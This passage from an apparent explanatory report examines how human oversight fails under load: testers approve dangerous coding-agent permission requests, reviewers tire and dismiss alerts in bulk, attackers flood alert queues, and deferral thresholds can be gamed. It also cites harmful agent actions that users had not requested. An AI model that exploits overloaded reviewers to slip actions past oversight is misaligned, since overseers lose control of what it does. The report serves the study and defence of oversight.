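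A high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the requests. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous request and nothing else approves 99.9% of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests closely. But a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design. To find out whether people notice danger, someone has to show them a dangerous request and record what they do.

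Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

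The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this decline, but only a small part of the overall failure, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous request. If people who click quickly tended to see it later, part of the decline comes from differences between testers rather than from fatigue.

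The study supports a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. Developers may well be more careful with their own files, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more attentive. The exact percentage probably won't carry over to other settings, but the real figure would have to be several times higher for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

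A common compromise is to have software screen every action and a person check whatever it allows. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers rejected six of those, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the software alone. A person who reads carelessly adds almost nothing as a second check, although the record would show that two reviewers approved the action.

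Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

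### Dismissing alerts in bulk

Analysts can also stop looking at whole categories of alerts. Ndichu and colleagues list three ways analysts cope with a constant stream of unimportant alerts: blanket rules that suppress every alert of a certain kind, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the severity scores tools assign. All three leave gaps that a capable attacker can use.

These habits are understandable, because most of the alerts they remove are unimportant. About half the alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre were benign triggers, and an analyst who has closed the same alert 200 times learns nothing from closing it again. Suppressing it is sensible if the rule covers only that machine, that behaviour and a limited period. A blanket rule hides the same behaviour on every machine, including one that an intruder has just taken over.

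Users of coding agents do something similar when they approve actions in advance. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules are so broad that they effectively allow any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

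Software design can encourage overloaded reviewers to give up oversight. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users of OpenAI's Codex previously had to choose between a mode that asked for approval frequently and one that avoided these interruptions but reduced oversight. Someone who finds 100 requests a day intolerable may choose the second, even if she would gladly have answered five.

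Bulk dismissal is more dangerous than careless reading in one respect, because nobody can notice an alert that never appears. A tired reviewer may still notice something odd, as about one tester in 20 did after 50 requests. However, a written dismissal rule is easier to correct than a habit of careless reading. Managers can list the rules, give each one an owner and an expiry date, and replay old attacks to see which alerts the rules would have hidden. If analysts are going to ignore a category of alerts anyway, a written rule for dismissing it is better than a record of reviews that never took place.

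### Escalating too little or too much

A reviewer who does read the case still has to decide whether to pass it up, and her own interests may differ from the organisation's. Let f be what a false alarm costs her personally, such as a senior colleague's annoyance. Let m be what a missed attack costs her if someone traces it back to her, and d the chance that someone does. If she thinks only of herself, she escalates when the probability of an attack, p, satisfies

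p > f ÷ (f + d × m).

Suppose a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, both for the reviewer and for the organisation. The organisation wants her to escalate any case with more than about a 9% (1 ÷ 11) chance of being an attack. But if only one miss in ten is traced to her, a miss is on average only as bad for her as a false alarm (d × m = 1), so her own threshold is 50%. She closes a case with a 30% chance of being an attack, although the organisation would want it escalated.

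If her colleagues never object to false alarms, f might be only 0.1. If every miss is also traced to her, her threshold falls to about 1%, and she escalates cases she could have settled herself. A single incident could switch the same person from one behaviour to the other. She may keep the next case to herself after a manager scolds her for waking him, or escalate everything for months after seeing a colleague dismissed over a missed attack.

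The formula is an illustration, and real reviewers also care about doing the job well. Their motives are hard to infer from outcomes. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on June 27 that the evaluation didn't need to stop, they may have worried about interrupting research for nothing, but they also had a harmless explanation that seemed to fit the evidence. Having reviewers write down the probability of an attack before they decide can help separate honest doubt from fear. An analyst who writes 30% and closes the case has judged the evidence reasonably but applied the wrong threshold. If she writes 2% for a case that most colleagues put at 30%, she needs training or better information.

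Managers can unintentionally discourage reviewers from escalating enough cases. If reviewers are supposed to escalate any case with at least a 9% chance of being harmful, about ten out of eleven cases that only just qualify will turn out to be harmless. A manager who complains about those ten is in effect asking reviewers to use a higher threshold than the written one.

The harm from escalating everything is less visible because the extra work falls on somebody else. In the earlier example of three senior reviewers, two extra cases an hour raised the average wait from 11 minutes to 51. The senior reviewers may then start approving cases without reading them because they assume the first reviewer looked properly, while she assumed that they would. It helps to require whoever escalates a case to recommend a decision and give a reason, unless the case is too urgent. This takes a few minutes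 and makes it harder to pass on a case unread. It could also discourage a nervous analyst from escalating, so the rule should accept "I don't know" as a recommendation if she explains what she checked.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

Software can over-escalate too if its designer doesn't account for the reviewer's attention. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Many were deliberately difficult, such as disguised dangerous commands and harmless ones that look alarming. The guard described earlier scored risk using fixed rules and a language model. Turan set the penalty for letting a forbidden action through at 50 and the penalty for a false alarm at 1. With those settings, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything.

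The result assumes that there is a right answer for each action. To test this, Turan had language models play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three simulated reviewers scored 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate. If chance alone would produce agreement 40% of the time, for example, that score would mean they agreed 71% of the time.

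Most of the disagreement came from the pragmatic reviewer, who called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Kappa was 0.71 between the cautious and compliance reviewers, compared with 0.42 and 0.47 for the pairs that included the pragmatic one. The reviewers evidently differed mainly in how much risk they accepted. In a channel staffed by both pragmatic and cautious reviewers, one could therefore appear to escalate too little and another too much, when the organisation has never told them how much risk to accept. But these three reviewers were invented characters, and human reviewers might agree more or less than these did.

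Turan then simulated what happens when the person who receives the escalations gets tired. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action. It depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ, and on a capacity, C:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A dangerous action is one that Turan labelled as needing approval or needing to be blocked, and it gets through if either the guard or the reviewer misses it. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at the 45th and staying at 20% from the 65th. The table compares the safest share of actions to escalate with escalating all of them.

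| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated everything, compared with 42% when it escalated only 64% of all actions. Turan simulated both the reviewers and their fatigue, so the result follows from the assumed formula and, as Turan acknowledges, isn't evidence of how people behave.

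The result also depends on the order of the reviews. In this model, an extra review does harm only if it comes before a dangerous action and uses up attention the reviewer needed for that action. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, the extra reviews would come last, where they could catch a few more dangerous actions but not cause any misses. Escalating everything would then be at least as safe as any other policy. A SOC can sort its alerts this way, but the user of a coding agent can't, because the agent proposes its next action only after she has answered the last request.

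The formula also assumes that reviewers never recover, since it counts reviews and ignores breaks, and that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If people start that low, cutting the number of requests from 500 to 50 will help much less than Turan's figures suggest, and the priority should be to make each request easier to understand.

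Two thirds of the actions are dangerous, which is also unusual. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous, and the guard escalates 26% of the safe ones, the rate at one of Turan's settings. Even this much more selective guard would send more than 250 requests to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, who would review most of them at the lowest level of reliability.

### Deliberate flooding

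An attacker can try to tire reviewers on purpose, by triggering many harmless alerts to hide a real attack. Turan simulated this with the same tiring reviewer, at a capacity of 25, and found that escalating fewer routine actions delayed the reviewer's failure but didn't prevent it. With a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, the reviewer missed the dangerous action 40% of the time after 50 routine ones. With a guard that escalated 26%, the reviewer caught it every time until there had been about 100 routine actions. By 250, the miss rate had reached the formula's maximum of 80% for that guard too.

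In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) call this kind of attack informational denial of service, by analogy with attacks that overload a website with traffic. They model an operator who monitors an industrial plant. New alerts distract the operator from the current one, and once too many arrive during an inspection, stress slows the operator down. The operator may dismiss an alert, escalate it, leave its inspection unfinished or never inspect it.

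Their defence makes some alerts less noticeable for a while, for instance by showing them in a pale colour without a sound. The operator can then finish the current inspection, and the muted alerts stay in a queue for later. The mathematics is simplest for an operator who drops the current alert whenever a new one appears. Let N be the average number of alerts that arrive during the time one inspection takes. If alerts arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of finishing an inspection is e^(−N). If the software mutes the next three alerts, the chance is

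e^(−N) × (1 + N + N² ÷ 2 + N³ ÷ 6).

Suppose an inspection takes 20 seconds and an alert arrives every 10 seconds on average, so N is 2. The operator finishes 14% of inspections without muting and 86% with it, but with muting starts an inspection for only one alert in four. For every 100 alerts, muting raises the number of finished inspections from about 14 to 21 and leaves 75 alerts waiting in the queue. Muting is clearly worthwhile only if the software is good at choosing which alerts can wait.

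Huang and Zhu prove that the risk rises with N, the arrival rate multiplied by the inspection time. Halving the inspection time therefore helps this operator as much as halving the number of alerts. This is a good reason to invest in clear handovers and ready-made searches, although an attacker can cancel the gain by doubling the number of alerts.

In the full simulation, the software learned by trial and error how many alerts to mute, from none to three, after each of four types of alert. This reduced the expected loss by 16% to 20%, depending on the type. The largest reduction was from $1,527 to $1,221, although these amounts depend on assumed costs, such as $300 for an unfinished inspection. The benefit was smaller for operators who could tolerate more distraction, and it disappeared when decoys were cheap to produce and made up more than 80% of the alerts. In that test the attacker had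 a fixed budget, so a larger share of decoys also meant more alerts overall.

No people took part, and every alert in the model comes from an attacker. In a real SOC, ordinary activity also sets off alerts, and only about one in 10,000 alerts at the Illinois centre belonged to a successful attack. It is therefore uncertain whether the software would reduce losses by close to 20% in practice.

*Two Can Play That Game* simulates a different defence, calling in more analysts. It models the SOC described earlier, where the usual queue of 1,175 alerts corresponds to an average delay of one hour. Anything above four hours is unacceptable, but even one hour is twice the thirty-minute budget for a break-in.

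The defender had a reserve of 28,800 extra inspections over two weeks, and software decided each hour how many to use. The researchers then trained an artificial attacker to cause the longest possible delay by generating extra alerts. The attacker could see the backlog and the remaining reserve. The researchers ran each version 500 times.

| Attacker's budget of extra alerts | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal to the defender's reserve, with a daily limit | Average delay never above two hours |
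| Equal to the reserve, without a daily limit | At most two hours in 97% of hours, and never above three |
| 10% larger than the reserve, with a daily limit | Above four hours in 22% of hours |

An attacker with a modest advantage in resources overwhelmed the defence. The researchers also prove that an attacker whose budget exceeds the reserve by more than 4,800 alerts can make the backlog severe whatever the defender's policy. Better scheduling can't replace missing capacity, so an organisation should decide in advance what it will do when the reserve runs out.

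The defence also had a weakness. When the researchers relaxed one assumption about how the attacker could act, the software overreacted to small increases and used its reserve too early. The delay then exceeded four hours in 12% of all hours. After the researchers retrained the software on these runs, it waited longer before using the reserve, and the delay stayed within two hours 95% of the time. They tried again and found no other attack that worked. A much simpler rule, which calls in just enough help whenever the backlog passes a set level, had delays of three to four hours in its worst run. Some organisations may still prefer this rule because staff can understand and predict it.

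The study measures only delay. In its model, analysts take the same time over every alert and never get tired. Huang and Zhu's model includes fatigue, but its operator has no colleagues to call. In a real flood of alerts, analysts who work overtime to clear the backlog may also become less accurate, so the true harm is probably greater than either model predicts.

### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is an invented case with a known answer that an organiser mixes into a reviewer's normal work. For example, airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The earlier section on thresholds described using planted attacks to test software, and Anthropic's experiment shows how to use them to test people's attention. Its design is safe to copy because only the displayed text was false, and approving it ran nothing dangerous.

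The test needs harmless cases as well as planted attacks, because a reviewer who escalates everything would get a perfect score on attacks alone. The results, together with the time spent on each case, can help distinguish the four failures.

| Failure | Planted attacks escalated | Planted harmless cases escalated | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving without reading | Few | Few | Seconds |
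| Dismissing in bulk | Almost none in the dismissed category | Almost none in that category | None, or many closures at once |
| Fear of a false alarm | The obvious ones, but few doubtful ones | Almost none | Normal |
| Escalating everything | Nearly all | Nearly all | Short |

For an agent's permission requests, "escalated" in the table means "rejected or passed to someone else". The patterns are what one would expect from each failure, not findings from a study. A reviewer who lacks training may also miss doubtful attacks, so a manager should read the reviewer's notes before deciding that fear was the cause.

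Measuring one person's detection rate takes many test cases. If an analyst catches 16 of 20 planted attacks, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Narrowing that range to about five points either side takes around 250 cases. At 15 minutes each, that is more than 60 hours of the analyst's time. For permission requests that take ten seconds, 250 tests would take about 42 minutes. Seeding is therefore practical for measuring individual users of a coding agent, while a SOC will usually have to combine results from a whole team.

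Tests also lengthen the queue. In the example with three reviewers, suppose the organiser adds one test case for every 20 real ones. The average wait rises from 11 minutes to 15 at 9 real cases an hour, and from 51 minutes to about two hours at 11 an hour. Any test case that a reviewer escalates also takes up a senior colleague's time, unless the organiser withdraws it first.

Reviewers have the least time for planted-attack tests when they are overloaded, which is also when the organisation most needs the results. Running the tests only in quiet hours would save time but would measure rested reviewers. The organisation could instead run a few tests in every kind of shift, combine the results over several months, and compare busy hours with quiet ones. If reviewers catch 80% of planted attacks in quiet hours and 50% in busy ones, the organisation can estimate how many more attacks they miss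 under load, and could use that estimate to replace the assumed curve in a model like Turan's.

Reviewers who know about the tests may become more alert, which is welcome, but their scores will then overestimate how well they would do without the tests. As in a drill, they should treat every case as real until the organiser says otherwise. Managers should be careful about punishing individuals for a missed test. In the formula for a reviewer's own threshold, punishment raises both the chance that a miss is traced and how much the reviewer suffers for it, and the easiest way to avoid punishment is to escalate everything.

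## Keeping the channel usable under load

Seeded tests can show that reviewers are missing attacks, but they don't shorten the queue. To shorten it, an organisation has to send reviewers fewer cases, make each review quicker or add reviewers. The cheapest option is to escalate less while the queue is long.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

The earlier cost rule compared the expected cost of an error with a fixed cost of review. Saketos and colleagues replace the fixed cost with a marginal cost, M, which is the cost of adding one more case to the current queue. It covers the review itself and all the extra waiting that the case causes. The software escalates when

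(1 − p) × E > M, which is the same as p < 1 − M ÷ E.

Suppose an error costs 50 units, a review costs 1, and a new case costs another unit for every case ahead of it.

| Cases ahead | Marginal cost | Escalate if the decision is less likely to be right than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% |
| 4 | 5 | 90% |
| 9 | 10 | 80% |

If a decision is 85% likely to be right, a person reviews it when four cases are waiting, but it goes ahead without review when nine are.

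These figures count only the new case's own wait, but the new case also delays those behind it. Suppose a single reviewer is busy 75% of the time and has four cases waiting. On average, about 12 more would arrive before she emptied the queue without the new case, and adding it makes each of them wait one review longer. The total delay from escalating the case is then at least 17 review lengths rather than 5, which lowers the threshold to 66% or less. An organisation that ignores later arrivals will therefore escalate too many cases.

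### Learning from late and partial feedback

The rule needs to know how often the software is right at each level of confidence. Saketos and colleagues estimate this with an algorithm called KL-PBD, short for Kullback–Leibler pessimistic Bellman deferral. It works as follows:

1. The software sorts its answers into confidence levels, for example by how many of 20 repeated answers agree.
2. For each level, it counts the completed reviews, n, and the share of them in which its answer was right, h.
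3. It calculates a cautious estimate of its accuracy, which is the lowest value q for which n × kl(h, q) ≤ ln T + ln(ln T). T is the number of rounds the system will run. The function kl(h, q) = h × ln(h ÷ q) + (1 − h) × ln((1 − h) ÷ (1 − q)) measures how poorly a true accuracy of q would explain the observed share h.
4. It works out the threshold for the current backlog and escalates if the cautious estimate is below it.

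With 100,000 rounds, 20 correct answers out of 20 give a cautious estimate of accuracy of only 50%. It takes 691 correct answers in a row to pass a threshold of 98%, 133 to pass 90% and 63 to pass 80%. A long queue therefore lowers both the required accuracy and the number of correct answers needed to demonstrate it.

The software gets feedback only from escalated cases, and the cautious estimate described earlier guards against the resulting bias. The feedback also arrives late, because a case counts only once an expert has finished it. When the queue grows, the software relies on old results for longer.

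Saketos and colleagues compare the algorithm's total cost with that of an ideal rule that knows every accuracy from the start. They prove that the gap grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so the extra cost per case shrinks towards zero.

They tested the KL-PBD algorithm on two small language models, which answered maths problems and medical exam questions. A question arrived in every round, but experts finished a review in only 35% of rounds, and the queue held at most eight questions. KL-PBD generally did much better than rules that ignored the queue. On the medical questions, agreement among a model's repeated answers was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 of the larger model's answers to a question matched, they were right only 79% of the time. A rule that treated the agreement score as the chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess cost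 of KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant of the algorithm. On the maths problems, the same rule did about as well as KL-PBD. KL-PBD+ had the lowest excess cost in all six tests.

The "experts" in these tests were the datasets' answer keys, and the theory also assumes that experts are always right. If reviewers get a share q of cases wrong, the threshold should fall by q, as in the earlier section on thresholds, and q probably rises with the backlog. Careless reviewers would also corrupt the software's estimates. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time and a reviewer who approves almost everything catches one error in ten. In her records, the software will appear to be right 98% of the time, so it will stop escalating cases that it gets wrong one time in five.

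### Why a moving threshold can help an attacker

The rule lets more doubtful decisions through when the queue is longest. If the queue is full, the software can't escalate and has to accept its own answer. This may be tolerable for a customer's question about a refund, but an attacker can fill a security queue on purpose and then break in.

Saketos and colleagues assume that the length of the queue doesn't affect how likely each case is to be an error. An attacker who floods the queue before attacking breaks that assumption. Suppose the software wants to close an alert and is 85% sure that it is harmless. The expected loss from closing it is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 units, less than the marginal cost of 10 units for escalating it with nine cases ahead, so the software closes the alert. But if a long queue triples the odds of a real attack, the chance of an attack rises to about 35%. The expected loss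 is then about 17 units, so the alert should go to a person.

An attacker could also train the system by repeatedly triggering harmless alerts at one confidence level, so that reviewers keep confirming their closure. After 63 confirmations, the software would close further alerts at that level without review whenever the threshold was at 80%.

The best reply to these objections is that the software can hold an action or contain a machine until a reviewer is free, so nobody has to accept a decision just because nobody is available to review it. Suppose isolating an innocent machine costs 5 units an hour, isolation prevents all the harm, and the eventual review costs 1 unit. With a 15% chance of an attack, isolation costs less than closing the alert if the review comes within about an hour and a half. With a 35% chance, that limit rises to almost five hours.

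Contained cases still need a review, so containment doesn't clear the backlog. An attacker who floods the queue could also trick the organisation into isolating hundreds of its own machines. A sensible compromise is to let the threshold move only for decisions that do little harm and are easy to undo, such as quarantining an email. For other decisions, the threshold should have a fixed minimum, and cases that don't fit in the queue should be held or contained up to a set number. Beyond that number, someone has to declare an emergency.

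### Choosing what to admit and what to review next

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) builds the choice of a default into the admission rule. The paper studies social media. In 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or one for every four million posts. The paper's software decides whether to leave a new post up or remove it, whether to send it to a reviewer, and which waiting post the reviewers should take next.

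The BACID rule estimates the expected harm of leaving a post up and of removing it, and picks the less harmful option. It then multiplies the expected harm of that option by how long the post would matter, to get the loss that a review could prevent. The post joins the review queue only if this loss, after weighting, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Reviewers take the next post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how hard each type is to review.

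Lykouris and Weng prove that the loss under this rule, measured against a benchmark with the same review capacity, grows at most with the square root of a post's lifetime. Without reviewers, or with reviewers alone, the loss can grow in direct proportion to that lifetime. If posts mattered for 100 times as long, the loss could rise a hundredfold without the rule but only about tenfold with it. Another version of the rule keeps one priority place in the queue for a post whose review would give the software useful information, so the software can keep learning when the queue is overloaded.

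This model shares two weaknesses with KL-PBD. It assumes that reviewers always see the truth and that nobody tries to manipulate the queue. In security, an attacker could flood the system with one type of alert, making that queue the longest and drawing reviewers to it while he sets off a different type. The admission rule is less vulnerable because a flood of one type makes admission harder only for alerts of that type. An organisation could keep the admission rule but reserve some reviewers for types with short queues.

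### Other ways to relieve the queue

A SOC can combine several further measures, since they affect different parts of the queue.

| Measure | What it changes | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning cases under workload limits | More correct decisions from the same capacity | Urgent cases wait for a batch |
| Capping review hours | Fewer cases per reviewer | Nobody reads the excess |
| Pausing low-priority agents | Fewer arrivals | Unfinished work, then a burst when the agents resume |
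| Calling in reserve staff | More capacity | Late or inexperienced help |
| Merging related alerts | Fewer arrivals but longer reviews | One wrong closure can hide a whole attack |
| Having AI gather evidence first | Shorter reviews | A failed search looks like proof of innocence |

### Matching cases to analysts

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe DeCCaF, a system for assigning fraud alerts. Most of them work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and a second predicts how likely each analyst is to judge a case correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without giving any analyst more cases than she can handle.

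Assigning cases as a batch can change who gets which case. Suppose Ana is 95% likely to get case 1 right and 90% likely to get case 2 right, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Each can take one case. Giving Ana the case she is better at leaves Ben with case 2, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the cases raises that to 1.80.

The second model needs only one analyst's verdict per past case, so a company can train it on its ordinary records. Alves and colleagues also train the fraud classifier on every case, including those that people would normally handle. Many earlier methods let the classifier specialise in the cases it keeps, so it would be weakest on the others, which it would have to decide when too few analysts were on duty.

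In tests with nine simulated analysts and artificial bank-account applications, the system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. This is a useful gain with the same number of staff, but it doesn't reduce the number of incoming cases or the time each review takes. Real analysts may also become less accurate when they receive only the difficult cases. Assigning cases in batches suits fraud checks that can wait until the end of the day. A SOC with thirty minutes to stop an intruder would have to assign cases every minute or two, so the solver would have fewer cases to swap between analysts.

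### Capping the hours and pausing the agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, risk level and period. When demand exceeds that limit, the system should slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers. To detect overload, the report suggests tracking the age of waiting requests, the time spent on each one, how often reviewers overrule the software, and how many seeded errors they catch. The report doesn't test these recommendations.

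Suppose each of the three reviewers in the earlier example can review carefully for five hours of an eight-hour shift. At 15 minutes a case, the team can review 60 cases a shift. At 9 arrivals an hour it receives 72, which is 12 too many, even though its utilisation over the full eight hours is only 75%.

What happens to those 12 depends on where they come from. If they are requests from the organisation's own agents, the agents can wait. If three of 11 hourly arrivals come from low-priority agents, pausing those agents cuts the average wait for the rest from 51 minutes to about 7. But an intruder won't stop when the reviewers reach their limit. For security alerts, a cap only determines how many go unread, so the organisation must also decide which alerts to leave unread and what to do about them.

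An agent paused halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so each agent needs a safe stopping point. If all the agents resume together, their saved-up requests arrive in a burst, so it is safer to restart a few at a time and watch the queue.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, explains why extra reviewers may bring only temporary relief. He defines the load on a review system as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If load grows by a fixed percentage a year and capacity stays the same, then

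years until overload = ln(capacity ÷ load) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate).

The three reviewers can handle 12 cases an hour and receive 9. If the caseload grows 30% a year, it will exceed their capacity in about 1.1 years. Doubling the team would delay this by only another 2.6 years. Hiring at a steady pace would delay the overload further but can't prevent it. Limiting how much each source may submit is more effective because it reduces the growth.

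Naito writes about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit AI-written material, and he hasn't fitted the model to data. The argument applies fairly well to a company whose staff keep adding agents, but less well to attackers, who ignore quotas. A quota per agent could also backfire if agents responded by packing twenty commands into one request. Naito's proposal would limit this by charging for countable features such as a document's length. The equivalent for agents would be counting the commands and systems in each request.

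### Reserve staff

Extra reviewers help most during a burst. In the earlier example, arrivals rose to 20 cases an hour for two hours, and three reviewers then needed more than five hours to clear the backlog of 16. Suppose two equally fast reviewers join them.

| When the two reserves start | Backlog when the burst ends | Time to clear it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 cases | 5 hours 20 minutes |
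| When the burst ends | 16 cases | About 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 30 minutes into the burst | 4 cases | About 20 minutes |

Late help is useful, but early help is much better, so reserves should be called in when the backlog reaches a set size, not when a tired manager decides to ask. The reserves will probably be slower than the regular team. If they took 30 minutes a case instead of 15, two of them would add only as much capacity as one regular reviewer. They also need working accounts and the authority to decide cases. Otherwise they can only prepare cases for the same three people.

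Organisations usually take reserves from other jobs. People doing work that can wait a day, such as tuning detection rules, are a better choice than engineers repairing the affected servers. Reserves should also review real cases regularly, because otherwise they lose the skill. Partly for this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping a share of decisions for people.

### Merging related alerts

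Merging related signals can reduce arrivals more than any other measure. In the simulated network described earlier, Canale started with 422,509 events a day. Detectors turned these into 4,732 signals, and merging those about the same person, device or service left 85 alerts. At 15 minutes each, the alerts would take about 21 hours of work, compared with 1,183 hours for the unmerged signals.

The software keeps a risk score, r, for each person or device and raises it with every new signal:

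new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w).

Here w is the weight of the signal, which is lower for rules that fire often. Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each raise the score from zero to 0.75, above the alert level of 0.7. The score halves every six hours, so older signals count for less. This is a practical way to combine signals that separate analysts would each dismiss.

Canale also let risk spread between linked items, for example from a laptop to its owner's account. With a limit of ten false positives a day, this raised detection from 62% to 81% of attacks that left traces in several layers of the system. But analysts also had more case files to open, 4.3 per detected attack compared with 2.2 when risk didn't spread. The method depends on accurate records of who owns what, and false positives rose by 64% without the device inventory.

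Merged cases take longer to read than single alerts and make review times more uneven, which lengthens the queue. But if ten 15-minute alerts become one 45-minute case, the work still falls by 70%. The more serious risk, noted earlier for AI models, is that one wrong closure can dismiss a whole attack. An intruder might hide a real attack in a case full of harmless events from a server known to be noisy. Closing a merged case should therefore require an explanation for its most serious signal, and any new kind of signal should reopen it.

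Merging also doesn't solve the problem of network growth. When Canale made the network ten times as large, the number of false positives from one merging method hardly changed, but the share of attacks that another pipeline found within the limit of ten false positives fell from 62% to 32%. The queue didn't get longer, but ten times as much ordinary activity could take an attack's place in it.

### Letting AI gather the evidence

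An AI tool can search the logs before the reviewer opens the case. If this saved three minutes a case, it would shorten the wait as much as hurried reviews did in the earlier example, and the reviewer would still make the decision.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models investigate security alerts. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave GPT-4.1 a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. The model had to decide what to search for and then dismiss or escalate each alert. The researchers tried five common ways of organising this work, including searching step by step, taking a majority vote of three investigations, and having the model check its own answer.

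All five dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The simplest method, with at most three searches and one decision, did best. Self-checking did more harm than good. In one version, the model corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

With the step-by-step method, the model dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30% when at least one search found something. But an empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong address or the wrong hour. A reviewer who reads "no related activity found" could easily make the same mistake, so the tool should show exactly what it searched for. It should also present the evidence before its verdict, or leave the verdict out, because a reviewer who sees the verdict first may look only for evidence that supports it.

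Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, a third challenges the proposal, and a fourth acts as judge. The judge may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or if the search has been thorough enough. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, only slightly more than the 18% that were attacks.

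These results are less impressive than they look. The researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts they used to test it. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, which fired only on attacks in this sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. This pattern wasn't available to the model in advance, but it shows that the test contained very little variety. Only two alerts concerned an intruder gaining higher privileges, the kind of attack a SOC most needs to catch.

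Other evidence is thinner. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a similar team of agents that gather evidence before reaching a verdict, and reports substantially fewer false positives than a single agent. Fewer false positives would shorten the queue, but missed attacks matter more. *From Hype to ROI* cites a study of hundreds of organisations that found productivity gains in security work after they adopted generative AI, but the study couldn't establish that the AI caused the gains.

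*From Hype to ROI* also simulates the finances, including the time analysts spend checking the AI's output and redoing work it got wrong. Most configurations lost money. When the most accurate models were fully autonomous and there was little uncertainty about their performance, the justifiable investment rose from about 10% of an organisation's operating costs to between 80% and 90%. Eliminating the cost of rework raised it only to 20%. The financial case is therefore strongest for removing human review, the arrangement with the weakest evidence of safety. An organisation that buys a tool to help its analysts may later come under pressure to let the tool close alerts itself.

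### Why agreement with analysts proves little

Organisations often test a triage tool by comparing its verdicts with their analysts' verdicts. A high rate of agreement mostly shows that the tool recognises harmless alerts, because almost all alerts are harmless. A tool that closed every alert would score almost perfectly, as it would in the random audits described earlier.

The majority-vote method in Tsegai and colleagues' test shows how a real tool could look successful to its owner while missing more than half of the attack alerts. It wrongly escalated only about 3 of the 1,022 harmless alerts but dismissed 54% of the attack alerts, and was right 90% of the time in that sample. With the same error rates and one attack alert in 10,000, it would be right about 99.7% of the time and still miss the same share of attack alerts. It would also send very few cases to analysts, so their queue would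 be short.

Agreement with analysts is also a poor measure because analysts make mistakes. If an analyst closes an alert from a real intruder, the comparison counts the tool as correct when it also closes the alert and wrong when it escalates it. A company that trains its tool to agree with analysts may therefore teach it to repeat their mistakes, particularly if the analysts were overloaded when they made their decisions.

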